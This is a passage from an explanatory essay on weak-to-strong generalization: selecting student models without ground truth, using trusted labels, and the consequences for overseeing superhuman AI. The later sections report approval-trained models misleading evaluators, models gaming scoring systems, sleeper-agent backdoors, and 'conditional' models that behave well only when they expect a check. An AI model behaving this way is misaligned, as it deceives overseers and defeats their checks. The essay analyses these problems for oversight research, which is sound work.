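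In their main training experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests of scoring, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. One explanation they offer is that a weak expert cannot solve the problem alone, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one harms it more.

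The scores were a less reliable guide to correctness than these results suggest. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics but −0.56 for general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so high scores tended to go with right answers under the smaller expert and wrong answers under the larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest using tasks with known answers to choose the expert.

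Students T and S show how a shared misconception can make the method fail. Suppose T is in a group with three copies of S, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the expert ignores question length. One copy's answer completely determines another's, which gives 1 bit. T agrees with each copy on 80 percent of questions, which gives only about 0.28 bits. T therefore scores about 0.28 on average against the other three, while each copy of S scores about 0.76. With three copies of T and one of S, the scores would be reversed. An expert that took the length rule into account could predict each student's answers from any other's, so all four would tie.

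Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were inconsistent when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, switching from honesty to deception generally lowered a model's own score.

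These tests may also be easier than the selector's problem. Models told to deceive can each give a different false answer, which makes their answers less useful for predicting each other. Students of one supervisor learn the same mistakes, so even their wrong answers can predict each other.

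## Adding a few checked answers or testing on tasks with known answers

Every criterion so far depends on an assumption that the selector could not check without correct answers, so even a few correct answers can help a lot. The selector could pay experts to answer some of the questions, producing *trusted labels*, or test a criterion on other tasks where the answers are already known. Surprisingly few trusted labels are needed if experts can supply them for the right questions. Testing on other tasks needs no answers from the task itself, but it assumes that results on one task carry over to another.

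### Checking the disagreements

On yes/no questions, a student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when it wins more than half of their disagreements, so checking any other question tells the selector nothing about which is better. Suppose the student wins 70 percent of disagreements. The selector picks n of them at random, gets the correct answers and counts the student's wins. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of random draws is likely to fall from its true value. Here it gives

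$$P(\text{observed share} \le \tfrac12) \le e^{-2n(0.7-0.5)^2} = e^{-0.08n}.$$

The right side is at most 0.05 when n is at least ln 20 / 0.08 ≈ 37.4, so 38 checks are enough. The inequality is loose, and an exact binomial calculation shows that 17 are enough.

Drawing questions at random from the whole set would waste most of the labels. Student M disagrees with its supervisor on 8 percent of questions, so the selector would have to label about 475 questions to get 38 where the two disagree.

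The number of checks needed rises steeply as the contest gets closer. The last column below assumes that the student disagrees with its supervisor on 20 percent of questions.

| Share of disagreements the student wins | Checks needed | Student's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 16 points |
| 70% | 38 | 8 points |
| 60% | 150 | 4 points |
| 55% | 600 | 2 points |
| 51% | 14,979 | 0.4 points |

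The cases that take many checked answers to settle are those where a wrong choice does little harm, so a selector with only a few checked answers can usually leave them unsettled.

But the selector doesn't know in advance what share of its disagreements a student wins, and a student that wins exactly half would also come out ahead in almost half of such tests. A stricter rule would accept a student only if it won more than 60 percent of the checks. With 150 checks, this rule would have at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a student that wins 70 percent of its disagreements, and at most a 5 percent chance of accepting one that wins half.

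### When there are many students

Choosing the best of many students takes more labels, because some will do well by luck. With 38 checks, the selector can be 95 percent sure that one student's observed share is less than 20 percentage points above its true share. Being equally sure about 100 students at once takes 96 checks in each student's disagreement set. However, one label can serve every student whose set contains that question.

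Researchers can choose questions that separate many models at once. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, tested a method for doing this on more than 1,500 pretrained classifiers. It needed up to 94 percent fewer labels to find the best model than the strongest alternative did.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* improves on this with CODA, a method that uses agreement between models. CODA treats the answers that the models jointly favour as a provisional answer key and uses it to estimate how often each model confuses one answer with another. It then picks the question whose answer should reveal most about which model is best. An expert answers it, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats. On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels.

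CODA also did much worse than random checking on two tasks. Over the first 100 labels, following its choices lost 2.3 times as much total accuracy as random checking on one task and 6.1 times as much on the other. On both tasks, one answer was much more common than the other, and CODA underestimated the imbalance. At one point, it chose a model that gave the same answer to every question. A selector looking for rare code flaws would face a similar imbalance. If most of the candidates copied one supervisor, the provisional key would also contain that supervisor's errors, and overturning the key would presumably take more labels.

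Weak labels are cheap, so the selector might hope to use thousands of them to stretch a small number of trusted ones. The usual method scores a student against the weak labels, then uses the trusted labels to estimate and remove the error in that score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most

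$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between being right and matching the weak label. If the supervisor is no more accurate than the student, ρ² is at most one half, so the weak labels can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. In the selector's case they may save almost nothing. For student M in World A, ρ is about −0.11, and all 1,000 weak labels would be worth about 1 percent more trusted labels.

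The theorem covers unbiased estimates from randomly chosen questions. It allows larger savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a multiple-choice test scored right or wrong, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

Stronger assumptions can give better estimates. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fit a statistical model in which several classifiers' scores follow a different distribution for each correct answer. The unlabelled data help separate these distributions, and the labels help show which answer each one belongs to. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, their accuracy estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. The 20 labels alone would give a standard error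 of about 9 points for a classifier with 80 percent accuracy. The method also estimated one measure of how well confidence matches accuracy as well as 539 labels would have.

That saving depends on the scores separating by correct answer. If most of the students copied one supervisor, the scores might separate by the supervisor's answer instead, and labelling 20 questions at random would cover only about four of the 200 long ones. Shanmugam and colleagues drew the labelled and unlabelled examples from the same distribution and leave other cases to future work.

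### What clean labels cost in Li and Cai's theory

For numerical predictions, the earlier result that only a few numbers are missing also limits how many labels the selector needs. Li and Cai define *regret* as the extra squared error of the selector's weighting of the students compared with the best possible weighting. With n correctly labelled random inputs, which they call anchors, they prove that

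$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{v_0^2\, d}{n}.$$

Here d is the number of unresolved independent differences between the m students' predictions, and it is at most m − 1. The constant v₀² is an upper limit on the average squared label at any input, after subtracting whatever the selector already knows about the answer. The size of the students' internal representation does not appear in the formula. With normally distributed label noise of variance σ² and enough labels, no method can beat a constant multiple of σ²d/n in the worst case.

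In the coin-flip example with two possible truths, ½u + v and its negative, the selector lacks only the average of the truth multiplied by u. It can estimate this by multiplying each correct label by that input's u and averaging the results. With n labels, the expected regret is exactly 1/n. The best choice without labels had a regret of 0.25, so five labels are enough to improve on it, and 25 reduce the expected regret to 0.04. A selector that knew only these two truths were possible would need just one label.

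Whether a student is better than its own supervisor is a separate question with its own cost. If their squared errors differ by a margin γ, the number of labels needed to tell which is better, with error probability δ, grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed, as in the yes/no table. Answering this for m supervisors at once adds a log m term inside the formula for the worst-case number of labels, but supervisors that make the same errors don't increase the number needed. In a simulation, as the number of supervisors rose from 2 to 256, the labels needed stayed at about 100 to 110 when the comparisons were duplicates and rose from 175 to 749 when they were independent.

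Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned can make d smaller, but Li and Cai say this knowledge is unavailable when the supervisors are language models. These results require squared error, a shared linear learning rule, and labels whose errors average to zero at every input. The last requirement excludes an expert who consistently gets one kind of question wrong.

Random labels can also miss a rare kind of input altogether. If such inputs are a share p of the total, all n labels miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and 38 labels, that probability is 68 percent. In a simplified model without label noise, Li and Cai show that each kind of input adds

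$$p\,B^2(1-p)^n$$

to the worst-case regret, where B is the largest value the truth could take on those inputs. The term shrinks as n grows because every kind of input eventually turns up in the sample. If experts can only label easy inputs, however, the hard ones never turn up, and extra labels don't reduce their share of the regret.

### Easy questions and shared mistakes

Students T and S give the same answers to all 800 shorter questions. If experts can answer only those, even a complete set of trusted labels can't show which of the two is right about the long questions. The labels can eliminate student U, which gets 200 of the shorter questions wrong.

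Choosing between students by their scores on easy questions assumes that the one that does better on those also does better on hard ones. Most of the relevant evidence concerns training rather than selection, and it is mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that all but one of the training methods it tested improved performance on complex problems even when the training data contained only simpler ones, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that the benefit of training at one level decreased significantly as the test level moved further away, whether the test questions were easier or harder. This held across model families and sizes.

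Findings are similar when a model is chosen on one dataset and used on another. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* cites studies in which accuracy on familiar data closely tracked accuracy on new data, and others in which the two were unrelated or negatively related. A student's lead on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on hard ones, unless the same ranking has held at several levels of difficulty. Even then, the ranking could change once the supervisor starts making systematic errors.

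Experts may also be willing to label the hard questions but make the same mistakes as the supervisor. In the diamond example, a person who watches the video of a convincing fake will say the diamond is safe. If the same person checked the cases where the students disagree, they would mark the imitating student correct every time.

A checker who shares only some of the supervisor's mistakes can still reverse the result. Suppose a student is right in 70 percent of its disagreements with the supervisor. A human checker judges correctly whenever the supervisor is right, but recognises only 60 percent of the supervisor's mistakes. The checker would then side with the student in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the disagreements, and the selector would wrongly rate the supervisor as more accurate. More checks would only increase confidence in that rating. The student would be rated more accurate only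 if the checker recognised more than 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71 percent, of the supervisor's mistakes.

The checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it can catch the supervisor's mistakes, because it mostly reflects questions that the supervisor also gets right. A useful check needs a source of information that the supervisor lacked, such as running the code, finding a proof or waiting to see what happens. Several weeks of work by an expert might also count if the supervisor's mistake came from haste, but would help much less if it came from a misconception that the expert shares.

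### A search scored on known answers

When nobody can supply trusted labels for the task, the selector can try criteria on other tasks that have them. The automated study by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents raised the best PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, shows how well this can work and where it can go wrong. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people prefer. The training data and part of the test data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the rest of the test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The other two tasks were checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code.

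The human researchers tuned four existing methods, including plain training on the weak labels and training only on those in which the supervisor was confident. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and their search cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| How the method judges weak labels or students | PGR on chat preferences |
|---|---|
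| Consistency and confidence when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
| A statistical model of when the supervisor is wrong | 0.78 |
| Whether the student's internal representation can predict the weak label | 0.75 |
| Supervisor's confidence, with the surest half of the labels first | 0.68 |
| How much the student's loss on each example falls during training | 0.62 |

The highest-scoring of the five combines several ideas from earlier sections. It first uses Contrast-Consistent Search and gives more weight to weak labels that match the result. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student and moves it towards those that raise the average of

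$$\left(1-|p-(1-p')|\right)\,|2p-1|.$$

Here p is the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The formula uses no correct answers, yet the method closed nearly all of the gap.

The result is good evidence that consistency and confidence can lead to the truth with these models and data. But a student that always preferred the longer reply, with complete certainty, would score a perfect 1 on this formula. Canavan and colleagues' stress tests exposed a similar weakness in Contrast-Consistent Search. The formula must therefore have worked because the pretrained student, the data or the earlier training steps favoured the right answers.

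The second method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and how stable the pretrained student's own preference is when the prompt changes. It then combines the label with that preference by Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A on a kind of question where it seems to be right 60 percent of the time, and the student gives B a probability of 0.8. The probability that B is better is then

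$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73,$$

so the method trains mostly towards B. This correction is only as good as the student's initial preference, which takes the place of the missing ground truth.

None of these methods needs correct answers once it has been designed. But the agents chose and adjusted the designs using unlimited PGR scores from what had in effect become a validation set, so the winner's score is probably too high. If 100 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would on average score about 0.125 above its true value. An error of that size could not account for most of the agents' improvement, but repeated scoring also lets a search adapt to peculiarities of the dataset. The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

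### What carried over

Tests on new tasks give a better idea of what the search found. The best method carried over to both mathematics and code, while the runner-up failed on code. Wen and colleagues kept both methods' components unchanged but allowed new settings. Tuning settings normally requires correct answers, so a selector who had to keep the old settings might get worse results.

The researchers attribute the runner-up's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate on code. This explanation is plausible, and it is useful because it gives a condition that the method needs. But the researchers used ground truth for the coding task to find out that the initial answers were worse. A selector deciding whether to use the method on a task without known answers could not measure the accuracy of the initial answers directly.

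The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, found no clear gain. It used the statistical model of the supervisor's errors, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so it does not show that the method that reached 0.97 fails at that scale. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, but the research write-up calls it one of the top performers.

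Wen and colleagues think the production model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped. They tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B", without letting the model reason first. This single trial of one method is weak evidence against automated search in general, but stronger evidence that a high score on a small model is not enough reason to trust a method on a large one.

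### Choosing a criterion is also a selection

Testing criteria on tasks with known answers leaves the selector with the same problem, except that it now chooses among criteria instead of students. It picks the criterion that did best on the known tasks, and using that criterion on a new task requires assuming that it will also do best there. The two-world argument applies again, because no result from the known tasks can rule out that the supervisor is always right on the new one.

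Some researchers adapt models to a new setting without any labels from it. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* points out that the successful methods still depend heavily on labelled validation data to choose between models. Label-free selection rules exist, but several studies have found that many of them correlate poorly, or even negatively, with accuracy in the new setting.

Adding validation tasks helps only if the new task resembles them. Suppose a criterion picks the better student on all ten validation tasks. If those tasks and the new one were drawn at random from the same population, we could be 95 percent confident that the criterion succeeds on at least 74 percent of such tasks, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If we had tried 20 criteria and kept one with a perfect record, correcting for the number tried would lower that bound to 55 percent.

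However, the new task is on the selector's list because nobody knows its answers, whereas people could find the answers to all the validation tasks, so it is not a random draw. The supervisor may therefore make different errors on the two kinds of task. Using hundreds of validation tasks would improve the estimate for tasks with known answers but would not remove this difference.

### Evidence that a criterion will transfer

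The selector can still gather evidence about whether the criterion will transfer. The first requirement is to fix the criterion and its settings before testing it on entirely new datasets. Different questions from a similar source aren't enough. Wen and colleagues found that some high-scoring methods exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data, and that these methods also did well on test questions meant to differ from the training data.

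The validation tasks should also include the kind of supervisor error the selector is worried about. A criterion that works when the supervisor's mistakes are random may fail when the supervisor misjudges every long question, so some tasks should have errors that are systematic, easy for the student to learn and common in its pretraining data. A criterion that still chose truth-tracking students on these tasks would deserve much more trust than one with a higher average score on ordinary benchmarks.

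It would help to know why the criterion works. If it depends on the student's initial answers being good, researchers can vary the quality of those answers on known tasks and find where the criterion fails. They can also widen the gap between student and supervisor in steps and see whether the criterion gets worse. Steady success across a wide range would support using it slightly beyond that range, but a decline near the edge would be a reason not to.

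The most direct evidence would come from a few trusted labels on the new task, collected after the criterion has been used to choose between two students. Experts can investigate a random sample of the questions on which the two students disagree. If the chosen student is right on 70 percent of all such questions, it would be right on most of a sample of 17 about 96 percent of the time. If the experts can settle only the easier disagreements, the result is direct evidence only for those, and applying it to the harder ones means assuming that it transfers.

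## Consequences for overseeing superhuman models

A few trusted labels can settle the choice between students only if somebody can supply them. When a model is more capable than any expert, experts may be unable to resolve the disagreements that matter most. Most published experiments are also weaker evidence for this case, because their weak supervisor is a small model instead of a person.

### When the supervisor is human

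Burns and colleagues name *imitation saliency* as one of two main differences between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because human text fills their training data. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small language models that supervised them, so imitation may have been easier to avoid than it will be with human supervisors.

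The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. Simple science questions like those in one of the benchmarks very probably appeared in the students' pretraining data, along with people's correct answers. No such text exists for superhuman knowledge, which may be harder to draw out of a model that acquired it indirectly. The AlexNet experiment is somewhat reassuring because DINO was pretrained without labels. Even so, both differences suggest that published PGR figures are higher than human supervisors would achieve with superhuman models.

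A smaller experiment by the same researchers suggests that a student would tend to copy human mistakes it can reproduce, but filter out random ones. They gave a linear supervisor only some of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student hardly improved on this supervisor. The researchers then added random errors to the labels of a similar supervisor. The student filtered out these errors and was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without them.

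Human labels probably contain both random mistakes and mistakes that people share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' scores for identical content spanned the entire scale, and suggests that people often have no real preference between routine replies. A student can average out that kind of noise, but is more likely to keep shared mistakes. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this in theory, finding that a supervisor's errors limit the student's performance when those errors fall within what both models represent.

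Most selection assumptions are weaker for superhuman models, because a student that has read a great deal of human writing may find common mistakes simple and consistent, be confident in them, and share them with its supervisor. Goel and colleagues explain weak-to-strong gains by complementary knowledge. For example, a student with 60 percent accuracy could reach 75 percent after training with a teacher that has 70 percent accuracy. Complementary knowledge is unlikely to help on questions where the student and teacher share a misconception.

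Human supervisors also have advantages. They can take more time, run a program or ask a colleague, so they can correct some of their mistakes. Kohli's estimates suggest that different people's errors overlap less than different models' errors. Burns and colleagues propose testing how much the differences matter by having third graders supervise today's strongest models.

People will mostly label today's problems, but the student will have to work on new ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that weak supervision becomes much less effective on data outside the original distribution, and that the student is sometimes less accurate than its supervisor.

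### Training on approval

Developers usually train models to earn human approval, which can lead models to make new mistakes that people would approve, as well as reproduce known ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

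| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

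An overseer who chose between models by approval would have picked the newly trained model in all three settings, although it was barely more accurate and its mistakes were harder to catch. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it does not reflect a change in which questions they failed.

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read, yet could pass all the evaluators' tests, which the model had never seen. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and still made more errors. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause.

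These models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. But later work found a similar pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80 percent, an increase of 48 percent. Four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims, also became more common.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check. It also finds Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved in practice than Anthropic's descriptions suggest. This is one researcher's experience rather than a controlled measurement, but it concerns much more recent models.

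### Why a wrong choice is silent

Reviewers who share the supervisor's mistakes will approve of an imitating student and mark a truth-tracking one wrong wherever it avoids those mistakes. Retraining the students on these reviews would push the truth-tracking one towards imitation.

Spot checks may not help. If separate verdicts were independent, an evaluator's chance of approving five wrong answers in a row on the reading task with the general reward would rise from about 2 percent before training to about 17 percent afterwards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that developers are human too and can be misled in the same way.

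Some failures eventually become visible, such as when a program crashes or a prediction turns out to be false, but others do not. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using an unsupervised method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method misses a violation, nobody sees the violation or the failure to detect it.

### Students that behave differently under checks

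An imitating student gives the answer its supervisor would give, whether or not anyone will check it. A *conditional student* answers truthfully when it expects a check and may answer differently otherwise. A student could become conditional without planning to, by learning that questions in a certain format are graded carefully. The more worrying case is a capable model that has goals of its own and behaves well during tests to protect them.

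Trusted labels can expose an imitating student, and a random sample of them gives a fair estimate of how often it is wrong. The same sample overestimates the accuracy of a conditional student, which answers more accurately when it recognises a check. Suppose such a student answers every question correctly when it recognises a check and 60 percent correctly otherwise. If it recognises 90 percent of checks, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 percent, but its accuracy in ordinary use is 60 percent. Adding more checks would make the 96 percent estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

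Retraining is less useful too, because the conditional student already gets most of the checked questions right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that once a model is faking good behaviour, training on outcomes puts no pressure on its goals.

A partial remedy is to record all of a student's answers before choosing at random which ones to investigate, so that the student can't adjust its answers to the choice. But if experts can investigate only short programs, the student can still tell from a program's length whether a check is possible.

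Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this already is. Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations. The resulting model was less aware of them and less misaligned. He thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement that Anthropic measured over 2025. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising evaluations and expects future models to hide misalignment more successfully.

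A method that detects conditional students may not detect imitating or approval-trained ones. Earlier researchers built a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt, and a probe identified its flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a similar probe on their approval-trained model, which had no trigger, the probe did little better than guessing.

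### The overseer's options

An overseer can report bounds on a student's accuracy instead of a single score. Suppose human reviewers are right on somewhere between 70 and 90 percent of yes/no questions, and a student disagrees with them on 20 percent. The student's accuracy could then be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. This range reflects the overseer's uncertainty, and it is wide enough to show people that they shouldn't rely on the student. But it gives little help with choosing between students, and the overseer still needs a way to estimate the reviewers' accuracy.

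Naming the assumption behind a choice takes little effort and shows critics what to test. Burns and colleagues do this for their own plan, which would use weak-to-strong training to help align an automated researcher. They assume, among other things, that pretrained models are not already deceptive, that concepts such as honesty come naturally to a superhuman model, and that the first useful automated researchers will be only moderately superhuman. They also point out that plans which look different often depend on closely related assumptions. A named assumption may still be false, and naming it helps little if no feasible observation could show that.

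Declining to select a student makes sense when a wrong choice could do serious harm and the current arrangement is tolerable. It avoids replacing the supervisor with a student that may be worse. But it also gives up any improvement a better student would have brought, and leaves decisions to the people whose mistakes were the original problem.

Restricting a model to checkable tasks keeps ground truth available. Leike believes such tasks could cover much of alignment research. For example, researchers can measure weak-to-strong progress with PGR and production models' behaviour with automated audits. But a superhuman model would be most valuable on tasks people can't check. A reader also pointed out in reply to Leike that checkable work contains many decisions that are hard to check. A model that writes research code must decide what to plot and which patterns to report, and people can't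 realistically review every such decision.

The remaining option is to collect some ground-truth labels, which addresses the problem directly. Training the student on weak labels first may make the trusted ones more useful. Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on ground truth averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original student and 78 percent after the student had trained on weak labels, compared with 82 percent for full training on ground truth. So a student trained on flawed labels can still contain much correct information that a modest correction could recover.

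Experiments can provide trusted labels even when every expert is mistaken, but some are too dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Charlie Griffin calls tasks that need such experiments "unsafe to verify". For instance, nobody could responsibly give a model control of a power grid to test whether it would misuse that control. Delayed outcomes require no special experiment, but they may arrive after developers have replaced the student or after an irreversible decision.

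Assisted human judgement is faster. Another AI system might look for flaws or break a problem into smaller parts, and a person would make the final decision. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. But an assistant that shares the student's mistakes could make people more confident in those mistakes. Testing whether assistance works requires tasks that are realistic, are too hard for people alone, and have known answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges that meeting all three requirements at once is difficult.

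### A judge for alignment research

Laboratories may soon face this choice in alignment research itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the goal as an AI system that can do this research at least as well as top human experts. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could help train models to evaluate research that is hard to verify.

Suppose a laboratory has trained two judges on past human reviews. Each reads 400 research reports and decides whether the evidence supports the main conclusion. They disagree on 60. Staff can settle 25 of these disagreements by rerunning experiments, and results due within a year will settle another 15. The last 20 depend on conceptual arguments that nobody can settle.

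Judge A is right on 20 of the 25 disagreements that staff recheck, so it leads judge B by 15. The other 35 disagreements could turn this into a lead of 50 or a deficit of 20. Across all 400 reports, A could be up to 12.5 percentage points more accurate than B or up to 5 points less accurate. A year later, A is found to be right on 10 of the next 15 disagreements, and its lead grows to 20. Even if A is wrong on all 20 remaining disagreements, which are about conceptual reports, it still ties with B.

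The laboratory can therefore prefer A on this set without assuming anything about conceptual research, but on the 20 conceptual reports A could be right every time or never. Carlsmith similarly thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science and should be fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, but he expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate. The laboratory could rely on A for empirical reports and treat its verdicts on conceptual ones as suggestions. Even the empirical result might not carry over to future reports if A can predict which ones staff will recheck.

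A good judge of individual reports could still contribute to a bad overall decision. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from UK AISI, considers how automated research might help estimate the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Suppose five studies support such an estimate and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all share one mistake that the judge missed.

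UK AISI expects undetected errors to be a bigger problem in automated research than in human research, even if the AI systems aren't scheming. One reason is that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make unfamiliar mistakes or use arguments that people cannot evaluate, and models with shared weights and training data may repeat each other's errors.

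### How much weight weak-to-strong generalization can bear

Leike thinks developers don't need to align a superintelligence directly, only to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He expects people to be able to read and understand its work. On this view, weak-to-strong generalization has to bridge only a moderate gap between supervisor and model, and good average results on measurable tasks are relevant evidence. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria. He suggests that models without good research judgement could try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication would catch accidental errors, but probably not errors that every copy of the model shares.

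Researchers who want worst-case guarantees, such as Christiano and colleagues, worry that a method could pass every test and still fail when a model can deceive all its overseers. This is a good reason not to base an irreversible decision on average PGR, but a weaker objection to using these methods where people can detect and correct failures. Unlabelled answers alone cannot provide a guarantee, so a worst-case approach also needs trusted information or an assumption about how the model works.

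Hubinger supports using automated researchers but thinks that aligning them may require solving some of the hard problems. He recommends studying models' internal computation and testing methods on *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way. Model organisms provide the missing ground truth because researchers know what a successful method should find. The sleeper agent was a model organism. The probe's failure on the approval-trained model shows that a method that works on a model organism may not work on misbehaviour that arises by accident.
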